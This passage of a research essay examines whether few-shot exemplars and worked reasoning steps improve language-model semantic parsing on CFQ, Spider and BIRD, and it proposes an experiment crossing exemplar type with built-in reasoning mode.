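A 2022 experiment by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh shows why results from mathematics may not carry over to parsing. They replaced the numbers in GSM8K exemplars with Greek letters, so that a step read "α + λ = π". PaLM's accuracy fell only slightly, from 27.4% to 25.7%. Removing the symbols altogether eliminated the benefit of the rationales. The exemplars had to show where numbers belong in a solution, but the specific numbers didn't matter because the model could take them from the new problem.

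In CFQ, the labels M0 and M1 also come from the new question, but the relation names don't. If the exemplars had a Greek letter in place of `executive_produced`, the model would have no source for the right name.

### Names that a model can't guess

Drozdov and colleagues tested this directly, but only in early trials. Codex scored 0% on CFQ when given only an instruction to translate into SPARQL, and 69.8% when given 15 plain exemplars. Its output without exemplars still looked like SPARQL, so it had evidently learned the language but not the version CFQ uses.

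Reasoning can't fill that gap. In the original data, "starred in" becomes `ns:film.actor.film/ns:film.performance.film`, a path through two relations that a model can't deduce from the question. Even with the simplified names, Codex sometimes wrote `sequel_of`, which sounds right, but the vocabulary has only `has_sequel` and `has_prequel`. Accuracy also dropped when Drozdov and colleagues cut the pool of exemplars from 1,000 to 15, because many relations then appeared in no exemplar.

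Exemplars may therefore still be necessary for vocabulary even if their rationales no longer matter. But the 0% score alone doesn't establish this. One wrong clause makes a CFQ parse fail, so some failures may have come from missed conventions, such as when to state a person's type. Drozdov and colleagues also didn't try giving Codex a list of the 52 names, which might have replaced many of the exemplars. The result also dates from 2022, and newer models may have seen CFQ's parses in training, because the dataset has been public since 2019.

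Exemplars matter much less in text-to-SQL, where the prompt does list the names because it includes the schema. In Shen and Kejriwal's tests on Spider, adding a plain exemplar raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by only one point. In *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (2025), which tests models that explore a database over several turns, three pairs of questions and queries raised GPT-4o's average score from 62.6 to 64.7, with little improvement after the second. Removing the exemplars lowered scores by a few points at most in these tests, compared with nearly 70 on CFQ.

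*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) examines which parts of an exemplar a model needs to write formulas. The model must break a programming request into numbered constraints, such as "C1: Python function", and join them in a propositional formula, such as P1 → (C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3). A program deleted pieces of the exemplar text one after another and kept a deletion only if the model still produced the same formulas for two test inputs.

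The program could delete 65% of the characters on average, and up to 87% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It deleted 73% of the notes that explain how one request relates to the previous one, but only 43% of the labels such as P1 and 46% of the constraints. This supports the idea that names and format matter more than explanation. However, the study used a single exemplar prompt and two test inputs, and the formulas only join constraints with "and". The notes also come after the formula, so they are explanations but not reasoning steps that lead to a parse.

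In the BIRD experiments of Liu, Li and colleagues, adding three worked exemplars to a prompt that already asked for reasoning raised accuracy by 3.3 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.3 for a 7-billion one and 0.1 for a 32-billion one. As in the math experiments, the weakest model gained most. GPT-4o mini gained 2.9 points, which doesn't fit the pattern, though its score with exemplars may be a copying error. These models had no built-in reasoning mode. None of the prompts combined exemplars without steps with a request to reason, so the gains could come from seeing three BIRD queries rather than from the worked steps.

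### Plain exemplars and the reasoning mode

A model with a built-in reasoning mode can reason even when its exemplars show no reasoning, but the exemplars may change how much the reasoning helps. In *SyntaxBench*, Qwen3.6-27B did worse at recognizing palindromes when reasoning was on, but only if the prompt contained exemplars, none of which showed reasoning steps.

| | No exemplars | One | Four |
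|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 91.9 | 89.9 | 95.2 |
| Reasoning on | 95.5 | 81.9 | 88.6 |

Reasoning helped by 3.6 points without exemplars but hurt by 6.6 points with four. Most of that loss came from true palindromes, of which the model recognized 91% with reasoning off and 77% with it on. A study that used only one of these prompts could have concluded that reasoning helps or that it hurts, depending on the prompt. Gemma 4 31B showed almost no difference between the modes on most tasks, so the pattern isn't general. The reasoning switch also changes the chat template and output length, which may have contributed.

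Exemplars that show only answers can also stop a model from reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open models for only the final answer to GSM8K problems. The models still wrote more than 16 tokens in 43.7% of cases, and most of these longer answers contained reasoning. Five answer-only exemplars cut the share of longer answers to 4.0%.

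The exemplars lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points when the models could write at any length, but raised it by 2.9 points when Ariel and colleagues forced a direct answer by writing its opening words and stopping the model after 16 more tokens. The exemplars seem to have taught the models something useful while suppressing reasoning that helped more.

Comparisons of CoT with direct prompting have the same weakness. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues checked, nothing prevented the model from reasoning when it was supposed to answer directly. The effect can be large even for a strong model. On competition problems, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off was 2.7 points more accurate with CoT than when asked to answer directly, and 16.0 points more accurate than when forced to. Zheng and colleagues asked for reasoning but showed exemplars without any, which raises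 the opposite concern.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether worked steps still help with parsing, researchers would need to vary the exemplars and the reasoning mode separately, with the same models and questions. Codex had no reasoning mode, so the results of Drozdov and colleagues on CFQ fill only one column of the design:

| Exemplars | Built-in reasoning off | Built-in reasoning on |
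|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | unknown |
| Plain | 69.8% | unknown |
| With worked steps | 75.4% | unknown |

The scores in the first column aren't strictly comparable, because the 0% comes from early trials and only five of the 15 exemplars in the last row had steps. A new experiment should use the same questions throughout and put steps in every exemplar of the last row, which is ordinary few-shot CoT when built-in reasoning is off.

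Let A(s, m) be accuracy, where s is 1 if the exemplars have steps and 0 if they are plain, and m is 1 if the reasoning mode is on and 0 if it is off. The value of worked steps to a reasoning model is A(1, 1) − A(0, 1). The interaction is

I = [A(1, 1) − A(0, 1)] − [A(1, 0) − A(0, 0)]

If built-in reasoning makes worked steps redundant, the first bracket will be near zero and, with Codex's gain of 5.6 points in the second bracket, *I* would be about −5.6. If the steps contain something the model can't work out from plain pairs, the first bracket will stay positive. It will be negative if the steps disrupt the model's own reasoning, which is how Pushkin and colleagues explain Mathstral's loss.

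If worked steps improve the output, the model may have learned a way of reasoning from them or just the vocabulary. Running every prompt with and without a list of relation names would help show which. If the steps help only when the list is missing, their main use is to show which name goes with which phrase. Replacing the names with invented ones would keep the model from relying on parses memorized in training.

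The direct condition also needs a check. A 16-token limit is too short for most parses, but the researchers could begin the output with `SELECT` so that the model has to continue with the query. Scoring should accept equivalent queries and find the parse wherever it appears in the output.

The benchmark also has to be large enough to detect the interaction. If two prompts differ in outcome on 14% of questions, as Llama's did on GSM8K, the 95% margin of error on Spider's 1,034 development questions would be about 2.3 points for the difference between two prompts and 3.2 for the interaction. On the roughly 12,000 test questions in one CFQ split, the margins would be 0.7 and 0.9. Many of the effects of reasoning on SQL are only two or three points, so a test on Spider could easily miss an interaction of that size.

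Researchers could fill the whole table using open models with a reasoning switch, such as Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They could not do so with the flagship models of three leading developers, because Ariel and colleagues report that these models no longer accept requests with reasoning turned off. Running the second column on those models is still enough to measure whether worked steps add anything to plain exemplars.
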